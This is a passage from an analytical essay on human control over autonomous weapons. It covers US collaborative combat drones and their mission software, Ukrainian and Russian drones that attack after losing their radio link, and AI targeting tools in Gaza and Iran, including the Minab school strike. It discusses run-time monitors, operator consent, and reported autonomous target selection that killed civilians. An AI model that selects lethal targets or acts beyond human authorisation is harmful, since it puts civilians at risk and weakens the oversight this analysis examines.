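In February 2026, a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours on orders of this kind, using mission software from Collins Aerospace. Taylor reports in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* that the crew switched on the autonomous mode from a ground console, and a human operator then sent the commands.

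In October 2026, the Air Force moved the controller into a fighter. An F-22 pilot sent broad instructions to one YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and performed simulated combat tasks. The demonstration provides good evidence that the link and the software work together, but much less about how well a pilot could control several drones in a real fight.

Task-level commands leave the pilot fewer decisions and let software influence those that remain. A pilot who orders a patrol chooses the area and must still consent to any attack, but if the software routes the aircraft along the northern edge, that affects which attacks are possible.

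Anduril's Lattice adds another step by breaking a broad order into separate tasks for a group of aircraft. Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) says the software proposes actions but does not authorise lethal force, and calls this "human-on-the-loop". The label fits only the flying, which the operator can veto, because each attack requires the operator's consent.

### Separating the mission software from the flight controls

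The Air Force has set a common standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), for the connection between the mission software and the aircraft, to keep each aircraft from depending on one company's software. The mission software interprets the order and decides where the jet should go. The manufacturer's flight control system then calculates how to move the control surfaces, much as the lower layers do on the X-62A.

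This division makes the mission software replaceable. In a February 2026 test, a YFQ-44A switched between Lattice and Shield AI's Hivemind in flight and completed the same mission tasks under each. The Air Force could in principle buy a better program without buying a new aircraft, or run the same program on aircraft from different makers.

The main advantage for human control is that a safety function can sit outside the program it checks. Hivemind already uses independent run-time monitors to keep the AI's behaviour within set limits. A designer could handle weapon release the same way, with a small, separate component that would release a missile only after receiving a fresh authorisation from an operator and would ignore requests from the mission software alone. As with other run-time monitors, engineers would not have to repeat the safety proof whenever the mission software changed.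 The published accounts of the CCA programme don't specify which software checks for the operator's authorisation.

Swapping programs can also confuse the operator. Two programs can complete the same patrol with quite different turns, so an operator used to one may misread the other. The operator needs to know which program is flying, and a mid-flight change should probably require the operator's agreement.

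The programme's one publicly reported crash came from the flight controls. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert, destroying the aircraft but hurting nobody. A review by the Air Force and General Atomics blamed an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the company's president traced the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) announced on 21 May that flights had resumed after software changes.

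A person's authority over tasks and weapons does not protect against this kind of fault. A run-time monitor may not help either if it uses the same wrong figure for the aircraft's weight. The calculation also matters after take-off, because the weight and balance change as the jet burns fuel and when it releases a missile.

According to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich argued that the response to the crash supported the Air Force's choice to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. Accepting that risk is reasonable when an uncrewed aircraft is flying over a desert. But it makes operations safer only if testing exposes the faults that matter in combat, and an occasional wrong decision by mission software is harder to find than an autopilot error just after take-off.

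### The turn that Search corrected

Major Greg Search, an Air Force test pilot, was the first in the service to operate a CCA. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, he describes the earliest live flight of one of these aircraft with its autonomy software. The aircraft had to hold an altitude and a speed inside an area on a map, and the software had to work out which way to turn to stay inside. This would have been easy for a human pilot or a simple autopilot.

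The aircraft made what Search calls an "inappropriate turn". He took over and sent it to a heading the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn and a mid-air collision. A specialist was on call throughout. Search doubts that such support will be available in combat, when the operators will be ordinary crews.

Search accepts that he was right to step in, but he worries about making that reaction a general rule. Existing procedures treat surprising behaviour as a malfunction, yet an AI agent may find a good solution that its operator did not expect. If operators cancel everything that surprises them, the Air Force will have paid for autonomy but will be using the aircraft as an ordinary remote-controlled drone. He wants crews to judge each surprise on its merits.

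To help them do that, he proposes a manual on how to supervise agents, which would apply to all aircraft that use the same software. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since a job that people find trivial may be difficult for software. It would give the risk of each task as a probability, based partly on simulator results. It would also account for how much attention the operator can spare, and rate a task as harder if the agent is likely to need more commands than the operator can give.

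His example is a routine patrol in which one corner of the area becomes unavailable. A human pilot adjusts the route without much thought, but an agent may cut the corner in a way nobody expected. He argues that current practice would lead to a change to Air Force-wide rules, an amendment to one aircraft's manual, or no fix at all. A shared manual would let crews diagnose the behaviour once and pass the lesson to the whole fleet. He rejects simply telling crews to expect the unexpected, because that is too vague to guide anyone. He also thinks Directive 3000.09 is the wrong place for such detailed rules.

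His approach risks teaching crews to treat unexpected behaviour as acceptable. An operator who has seen fifty harmless surprises will probably react more slowly to the fifty-first, which may be a real fault. The Patriot crews had learned a similar trust in their system. Judging a manoeuvre on its merits also takes time and information that a fighter pilot in combat may not have.

Some simple arithmetic shows when patience makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a surprising manoeuvre is a fault, *D* the damage if the operator lets a fault continue, and *C* the cost of interrupting a manoeuvre that was actually fine. The operator should step in when:

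p × D > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + D)

To use invented figures, if a fault would do four times as much damage as a needless correction, the operator should step in once the chance of a fault passes 20%. If the drone is near other aircraft and a fault would do 1,000 times as much damage as a needless correction, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. On a test flight, a change of heading does very little harm and a collision could kill people, so Search was right to intervene even if the turn was probably harmless. In combat, a needless correction can do serious harm too. Search imagines an agent that saves a pilot's life by distracting an opponent, and notes that the same agent could cause a collision with a friendly aircraft.

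The formula supports his call for probabilities in place of gut feeling, but testers would have to measure *p*. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one surprise in 1,000 is a fault, they would need about 3,000 consecutive surprises without a fault, all in combat-like conditions. Search acknowledges that a bug in the latest update can cause errors in an agent no matter how much good training it has had, so a new version may require repeating much of that testing. For rare and serious faults, the manual's probabilities would often be rough guesses.

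Fixed limits can reduce how many surprises people have to judge. If the agent cuts the corner but stays inside the permitted area, the operator can leave it alone and engineers can study the manoeuvre after landing. If it enters the closed corner or comes too close to another aircraft, the operator or a run-time monitor should treat that as a fault, whatever the reason. Search's proposal is compatible with such limits. He expects agents eventually to handle everything from engine start to the return to base, except choosing targets and using weapons.

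### Cockpit, command aircraft or ground station

The person who gives these orders could sit in a nearby fighter, in a larger aircraft such as the E-7A, or on the ground. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a trade-off between responding quickly to a local fight and directing forces across a whole campaign. It favours control by the mission leader when the situation changes fast, and by a command centre when many aircraft must concentrate on one objective.

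In its example, F-35s and drones are hunting enemy fighters together when the command centre learns that enemy jets are about to attack a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre can send the drones to protect that aircraft, but the F-35 pilots must then continue with less help and in more danger. The pilots would probably have kept the drones, and they might have been wrong because they had less information about the wider battle.

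| Where the controller sits | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter cockpit | Close to the fight, with a short link and direct knowledge of what the formation is doing | Must also fly and fight in their own aircraft |
| Command aircraft | Wide radar picture, and no fighter to fly | May depend on a fighter for identification, and is itself a valuable target |
| Ground station or command centre | Broadest picture, and room for more staff | Depends on long links that can add delay or fail |

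The same drone may have several controllers during one flight. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want to pass control of drones between them. Each transfer needs a rule about who is in charge. At Woomera, the E-7A operator formally took custody of the MQ-28. A good design would give only one person at a time authority over weapons and require the new controller to accept it explicitly. Any attack order from the previous controller should probably lapse at the handover, since the new controller may not know why it was given.

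F-22 pilots are due to be the first airborne controllers for the US aircraft, and they will be busy. On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that operators already face a "massive cognitive load" and said of the connected force that "we risk drowning people in the data".

Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, but the Air Force's current plan is unclear. Search suggests that a pilot racing to intercept an enemy might have time for only one command every five minutes. If each command goes to one drone, a pilot could instruct each drone every 15 minutes with three drones, or every 40 minutes with eight. Giving one order to the whole group would help, but each attack would still need separate consent. Search also suggests that one person might manage hundreds of drones on fixed patrols, but only one if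 they had to land it by joystick. As in the supervision formula, the limit depends on how much attention each aircraft needs.

Cropsey wants the remaining decisions to be simple and intuitive, and compares the ideal display to a smartphone that hides its complexity. This would reduce the pilot's workload but could remove information needed to spot an error. On the Vincennes, the simple label "F-14" was wrong. A display for weapon decisions should be easy to read and still show which sensor identified the target, how old the data are, and whether a second source agrees.

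Dividing the work may be more practical than simplifying the display. The fighter pilot could direct the drones' movements while an operator on a command aircraft checks and authorises their attacks, as the E-7A operator did. The operator could give each target more attention than the pilot could. But the extra link adds delay, and if it fails, the drones cannot fire unless the authority passes back to the busy pilot. Designers would have to decide in advance whether to allow that.

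### A larger exercise in Florida

The Air Force planned to try these arrangements in December 2026 at Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for its own CCAs. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports from flight-tracking data that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. On 3 December, the Air Force confirmed only that the aircraft had left for the exercise, and it had not announced any results.

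Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the unit preparing the aircraft for service, said in September that the exercise would include the first live demonstration of the drones' full sequence of actions alongside older and newer fighters. He expected the demonstration to be small and hoped it would build trust in the aircraft. He mentioned practical questions such as whether the radio works and whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly.

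Trust in the aircraft is useful only if it matches their reliability. The most informative results about the control points would be how long operators took to authorise an attack, how often an order arrived too late or went to the wrong aircraft, and how many mistaken targets operators refused. To measure those refusals, the organisers would need to include some mistaken targets as test cases.

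## Attack drones that lose their radio link in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine often lose contact with their operators in the last seconds before impact. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video from the drone's camera until they hit something and explode. The pilot can break off the attack at any moment while the radio link works. The two armies jam each other's links, and both now use software that can finish an attack without a link.

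### Why jamming removes the last control point

Jammers are often close to what they protect. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers with a radius of about 200–300 metres. A drone flying at 25 metres per second, for example, would cross that distance in 8 to 12 seconds. The picture is usually clearest near the target, so a pilot who had mistaken a delivery van for an army truck would be most likely to notice the error during those seconds. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds. At the same speed, even a pilot with a working link would have to order the drone to turn away at least 50 to 75 metres before impact.

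The link can also fail without enemy action. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and Ukrainian jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates by satellite, and a steep dive can point its antenna away from the satellite, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told Business Insider in an interview relayed by Dnes.bg. Designers should therefore treat link loss as a normal part of an attack.

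When a manually flown drone loses its radio link, it usually crashes. Jamming the link therefore in effect aborts the attack, but nobody chooses where the drone and its explosives come down.

### Five responses to a lost link

Software gives designers a choice about what happens next.

| Response | What people must decide beforehand | Can the drone attack without further approval? |
|---|---|---|
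| Return | A route and a landing place where an armed drone endangers nobody | No |
| Loiter | Where to wait, for how long, and what to do when the battery runs low | No, unless the waiting ends in one of the last two responses |
| Abort | Where the drone should come down, and whether to disarm the warhead | No |
| Continue to a selected target | Which object to attack, and how long the approval lasts | Yes, against an object that a person selected |
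| Search for a new target | Which kinds of object to attack, in what area and for how long | Yes, against an object that perhaps no person has seen |

All five need settings, but only continuing and searching need someone to decide on the use of force before the link fails. A drone that continues acts on consent an operator has already given, while one that searches acts within preset limits. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a mixed approach in which the operator guides the drone to an area and it searches there if it loses contact. He warns that if a drone flies a long way on its own, for example 200 kilometres, an error could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

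A drone that loses its link can also keep flying and leave the attack for later. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance module, has a mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, after which the pilot can take over again. The pilot gives up control of the flight for a while but still decides whether to attack. The module also requires a PIN code before each mission to activate its targeting function, which adds a control point before take-off.

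Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt. The pilot can still stop the attack, but the cable adds weight and reduces the drone's payload and endurance, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

### Terminal guidance, from lock-on to impact

Terminal guidance is onboard tracking that steers a weapon to its target over the last stretch of flight. A Ukrainian crew used it near Borysivka, a Russian-held village close to the border, after a reconnaissance drone spotted signs of a Russian drone team moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but jamming brought both drones down. A third pilot, Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator, Bober, compared the camera image with a digital map and confirmed the building.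 Lipa locked on to it and flipped a switch that gave control to the software.

The Bumblebee dived, lost its link completely near the ground and hit an outside wall. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes the attack and says it is unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

People made decisions when they assigned the mission, when Bober confirmed the building and when Lipa locked on. In a system like this, the operator consents to the attack before the dive and may still be able to veto it while the link lasts. With VGI-9, for instance, the pilot can make small corrections after lock-on if the link holds, but once it fails, nobody can correct or stop the drone.

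The tracker may have very little information about its target. In a module made by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, a switch puts a red square around the target. One algorithm then follows the target's movement while another flies the drone. CSIS describes an even simpler tracker on the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone. This tracker follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or any other type of vehicle. Only the operator knows what the object is. If another vehicle passes in front and the tracker switches to it, the tracker probably cannot detect the mistake.

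It is hard to tell how common these systems are. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. By August 2026, many Ukrainian drones could lock onto a target, according to the regiment's analyst. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* still describes drones with AI guidance as a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used, but notes that reliable numbers are unavailable.

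### Hit rates and stray drones

According to CSIS, guidance over the last stretch of the flight raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. These figures come from interviews, not a controlled trial. CSIS reports that people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but companies that sell guidance have an interest in high figures.

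How much guidance improves the success rate depends on which pilots it is compared with. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed only 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. Compared with those pilots, guidance would multiply the success rate by about 1.4 to 2.7, less than the three to four times in CSIS's summary. Commanders may also give guided drones to better crews, which would make the guidance look more effective than it is. The definition of a hit is also loose, because operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius". It will probably hit the tank, but perhaps not the part they aimed at.

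Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot, Mex, on a 20-kilometre strike against what appeared to be a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Guidance can evidently make a difference in individual attacks, but a single successful strike isn't enough to establish a success rate.

A higher success rate should also mean fewer stray drones. Taking the middle of each CSIS range, 15% and 75%, the number of failed drones for each successful one is:

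- without guidance, 0.85 ÷ 0.15 = about 5.7
- with guidance, 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = about 0.33

Guidance would therefore cut the number of failed drones per hit by a factor of 17. This is a serious argument for it, since each failed drone may carry live explosives to a place nobody chose.

However, manual and guided failures may not be equally dangerous. A manual drone that loses its link may come down in an empty field, whereas a guided drone whose tracker has switched objects will hit the wrong one. If each guided failure were more than 17 times as likely to hurt a bystander, the advantage would disappear. CSIS doesn't report where the failed drones landed, so we can't check this. I expect guidance to reduce stray hits in open country with little civilian traffic, and to help much less in a town, where people and vehicles often pass between the drone and its target.

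Guidance also allows attacks that jamming would have stopped, so the total number of mistakes could rise even if the rate per hit falls. It lets more people operate the drones, because soldiers can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. But this training mostly replaces flying practice and doesn't make it easier to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

### How consent ages

As with the uncrewed jets, an approval to attack can go out of date while the drone is still flying. For a moving vehicle that nobody is tracking, the uncertainty is easy to calculate:

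Greatest distance = speed × time

Possible area = π × distance²

At 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, this gives:

| Time since anyone saw the vehicle | Greatest distance from that point | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 0.03 km² |
| 1 minute | 600 m | 1.1 km² |
| 5 minutes | 3 km | 28 km² |
| 20 minutes | 12 km | 452 km² |

The area grows with the square of the time, so doubling the delay quadruples the area. Suppose every 5 square kilometres contains one vehicle that the drone could confuse with the target. The circle will probably contain none of these vehicles after a minute, but about 90 after 20 minutes. Roads and obstacles make the real area smaller, but they may also bring more traffic into it.

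Just Security gives a military example of the same problem. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, the software has to identify which ones belonged to the formation the commander approved. Whether the scattered tanks would still count as a "specific target group" under US policy is a separate legal question.

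A tracker that follows the vehicle continuously keeps the approval from going out of date in this way, because it never has to find the vehicle again. But the surroundings still change. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in 10 seconds, enough to move from safety into the blast. Approval to strike a building can go out of date for the same reason, even though the building doesn't move.

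### Operation Spiderweb: designated aircraft and lost signals

In June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled drones by truck close to Russian air bases and used them to attack parked military aircraft. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that the drones attacked four bases and destroyed more than 40 aircraft. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, which is a weaker claim because a damaged aircraft may fly again.

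The SBU's head, Vasyl Malyuk, told Interfax-Ukraine that operators arrived at a control centre at 5 a.m. and each received a particular aircraft, a model of the terrain and a route. According to an SBU statement quoted in Firstpost's *Ukraine releases new footage of daring AI drone strikes*, the operation combined AI with manual control. Some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route using AI, and their warheads went off on contact with "a specifically designated target". Janes also thinks operators probably took manual control once the drones reached the bases.

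According to this account, the drones continued to targets that people had selected. Their approval would go out of date only slowly, because a parked bomber is large, distinctive and unlikely to leave within a few minutes, and an air base contains few civilians.

Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* concludes instead that people did not fly the drones manually, based on the drones' movements and the likely absence of operators nearby. The absence of nearby operators is weak evidence, because Malyuk described operators working from a control centre. Just Security says the drones could identify and prioritise targets by camera. That may be true, but the SBU's account, in which drones were allocated aircraft, doesn't suggest that the SBU let them choose targets freely. The SBU statement refers only to "some drones", so it is unclear how many finished without a link. It is also unclear what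 a drone would have done if its allocated aircraft had already left.

### The V2U and the strike in Zaporizhzhia

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition that can search for and select targets by itself, according to Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR). Russia has used it in combat since February 2025. When HUR published its findings that June, Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) called the drone a significant step forward "if these reports are true". Around then, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target.

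The best-documented change is in the communications of Russia's V2U drone. Examples that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, which allowed some contact with an operator. CSIS reports that those from October and November had no modem or other external link. Nobody could have approved or stopped an attack by these later drones after launch. A drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio, so the missing link does not prove that they selected their own targets. The evidence that they did is the recognition software that Ukrainian specialists describe and the drones' observed behaviour. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

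In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign of autonomous target selection, but an operator could have ordered the attack, because V2Us still carried modems a month later and, according to Calibre Defence, HUR indicates that an operator can fly the drone. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records injuries at a market, but it relies on press reports. The idea that V2Us coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings is an inference from pictures, as CSIS acknowledges.

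Calibre Defence also doubts how well the V2U can recognise targets. Tanks and howitzers look different from almost everything else near the front, but both armies use civilian vehicles for much of their transport. The software would have great difficulty recognising one of these as military unless it detected uniformed soldiers getting in.

The evidence is stronger for a later attack by a different drone. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation in which a CSIS researcher called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with autonomous targeting.

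Russian operators had sent the drone towards the station, and onboard software chose the final aim point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that investigators found unencrypted code on the recovered computer, listing the kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack, including propane tanks. Ukrainian air-defence officials detected no radio traffic from the group of about six drones. This code is much better evidence of target selection than a missing modem, although the investigators worked for one side in the war.

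People had chosen a petrol station as the drone's target, but the drone failed to clear an apartment building and hit its wall. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a flight error. A pilot with live video might have avoided the building, but might then have hit the petrol station. Keeping a late control point would not have corrected the choice of target.

The Molniya also shows how quickly authority can shift between versions of the same drone. In the basic version that CSIS describes, an operator selects the target and the software continues if the link fails. Russia reportedly began test-flying the more autonomous version in May 2026, after months of trials with the V2U.

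Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in a mid-2024 test near Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian quadcopters cut their radio link, searched for targets and attacked without human input. The attack reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). McAuliffe notes that the drones were reportedly pre-programmed, which casts doubt on whether they selected their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has also said that Ukraine attacked fuel storage and military equipment in Crimea with a drone that could select targets without a pilot. McAuliffe reports that this drone is not yet in mass production.

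These tests seem to conflict with Ukraine's official position. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, and that officials and companies have discussed relaxing the ban. Small Wars Journal describes the rule as a ban on any use of AI in the final stage. That would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukraine's defence ministry openly promotes, so Tom's Hardware's narrower description is more plausible.

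### What an advance decision must specify

If a drone is allowed to attack after losing its radio link, the operator has to decide everything before the link is lost, including what could otherwise have waited. The operator needs to set at least a target, an area, an expiry time and conditions for aborting.

If a drone continues its attack after losing the link, its target should be the particular object the operator saw, not just "a truck". A drone that searches for a target can only work from a description, so the description has to be limited to things that software recognises reliably and civilians don't use, which might allow howitzers but would rule out pick-up trucks.

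The area has to cover the drone's approach as well as the target's possible location. In Zaporizhzhia, the drone hit a building on its approach. For a moving target, the area also has to match the time limit, because a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second can get from the centre of a circle with a 500-metre radius to its edge in 50 seconds.

The expiry time depends partly on how soon the drone could confuse the target with something else. If the tracker loses the target, the longest safe gap is roughly:

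Longest gap = distance to the nearest similar object ÷ combined speed of the two objects

If another truck is 300 metres away and both trucks can move at 10 metres per second, they could meet after 300 ÷ 20 = 15 seconds. If the tracker loses the target for longer than that, the truck it finds next may be the wrong one. The limit on this gap should be shorter if people could walk into the blast area in that time.

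Abort conditions are only useful if the drone can detect them. A drone needs little more than a timer and a reliable signal that the track has gone to follow the order "Abort if the tracker loses the target for two seconds". The operator should not count on a drone to follow "Abort if civilians appear", because that requires software that can recognise civilians from a fast-moving camera. The order must also specify where an aborted drone comes down and what happens to its warhead.

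For a truck in open country, a complete permission might allow the drone to attack the vehicle in the operator's image, within 500 metres of its current position, during the next 40 seconds. If the tracker loses the truck for more than two seconds, the permission would require the drone to turn away and land in the empty field to the north with its warhead disarmed. The ground station should save the image, the time and the operator's name at lock-on, because a drone without a link may leave no video or operator log of what happened next.

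A permission this narrow can't cover a 20-minute flight towards a moving truck. The crew would have to see the truck again and reapprove the attack near the end of the flight, choose a target that stays in place, or call off the attack.

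## Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

A Ukrainian pilot who uses terminal guidance picks the target and leaves the last stretch of flight to software. In Gaza and Iran, armed forces have used software much earlier in the engagement sequence, to list people and buildings for officers to consider attacking. An officer can approve every strike and still have little influence over whom the force attacks. If a program searches records on a million people and shows an officer 50 names, the officer can refuse any of the 50, but the program and the people who set it up have already ruled out the other 999,950.

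### How Lavender reportedly scores people

Lavender is an Israeli program that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what the public knows about its use comes from Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an article in the Israeli magazine +972 based on testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers.

In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was Lavender or a program built on the same technology. The tool starts with people whom the military already suspects of belonging to a militant group. An algorithm searches surveillance data for characteristics they share, then searches the rest of the population for people who resemble them. Engineers call this positive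 unlabelled learning, because the training data include labelled examples of suspects but no confirmed examples of civilians.

Nobody outside the military has a full list of the inputs. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, describes a very similar "target machine". Its signs of suspicion could include a person's social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspect, or repeated changes of phone or address. Changes of phone or address are a poor sign in a war that forces civilians from their homes, because those civilians change both too.

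Officers reportedly set the score above which the military could treat a person as a target. The scale ran from 1 to 100, and the program was right about 90% of the time, according to the summary in Fortune (2024). Abraham reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one officer estimated that he spent about "20 seconds" on each name, mostly to check that the target was male.

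At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and checking that each person was male would catch only the women among them. These figures don't show how many of the 3,700 the army attacked, or what it counted as an error.

Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when a marked person's phone enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses such a tool and warned that a phone's location is not accurate enough to establish where its owner is.

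### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one.

| | Abraham's sources | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | Lists of people to kill | Up-to-date information on militants, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack" |
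| What analysts do | Spend about 20 seconds on a name | Independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the IDF's own restrictions |
| How officers decide on civilian harm | By a limit set in advance | By an individual assessment of each strike |

Much of this disagreement could be a difference between rules and practice. The IDF describes what its directives require, and Abraham's sources describe what they say officers did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the directives under pressure. The IDF's denial that any AI system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation, unless the unit had stopped using that tool or the IDF doesn't consider a score to be a prediction when analysts review it.

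The claims about the 37,000 names, the 20 seconds, the error rate and the sweeping approval come only from anonymous testimony, while the scoring method and the location alerts have other support. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

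### What the software did in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

In the war on Iran, the main program was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from more than 150 sources. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) reports that Maven ran several language models, including Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was then in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven identified top-priority targets and helped staff choose weapons for them. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a demonstration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer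 in which the software found possible targets and moved them into a queue for commanders. Staff had previously moved such detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says that people still made the important decisions. Its spokesman told Manson that AI did the initial screening so that analysts could focus on verification. In a statement carried by the Czech site natoaktual.cz, the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot at and when. He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

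A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared many of them before the war, and several teams could work in parallel, so the average doesn't measure how long people spent on each target. Finding out how carefully anyone checked a target requires following a single case through the process.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the targeting is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

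The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets. Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

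Several later checks could have caught the mistake. Staff had previously spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this attack they used Maven to do much of that work in several minutes. Some expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts.

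Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that its sources blamed people. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* notes that Bloomberg did not find that AI chose the school by itself or ordered the strike.

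These accounts are compatible with Bloomberg's finding that staff relied too much on AI. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it. The software then passed the label on quickly, and some staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound. The Patriot crew in 2003 had similarly treated a missing IFF reply as evidence.

The inquiry's findings remain unpublished. In October, officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. UN investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by then.

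### Five control points before the final approval

Other people make at least five decisions that shape a proposal before it reaches the officer who approves it. They choose the data, the score threshold, the permitted civilian harm, the order of the queue and the number of targets wanted each day.

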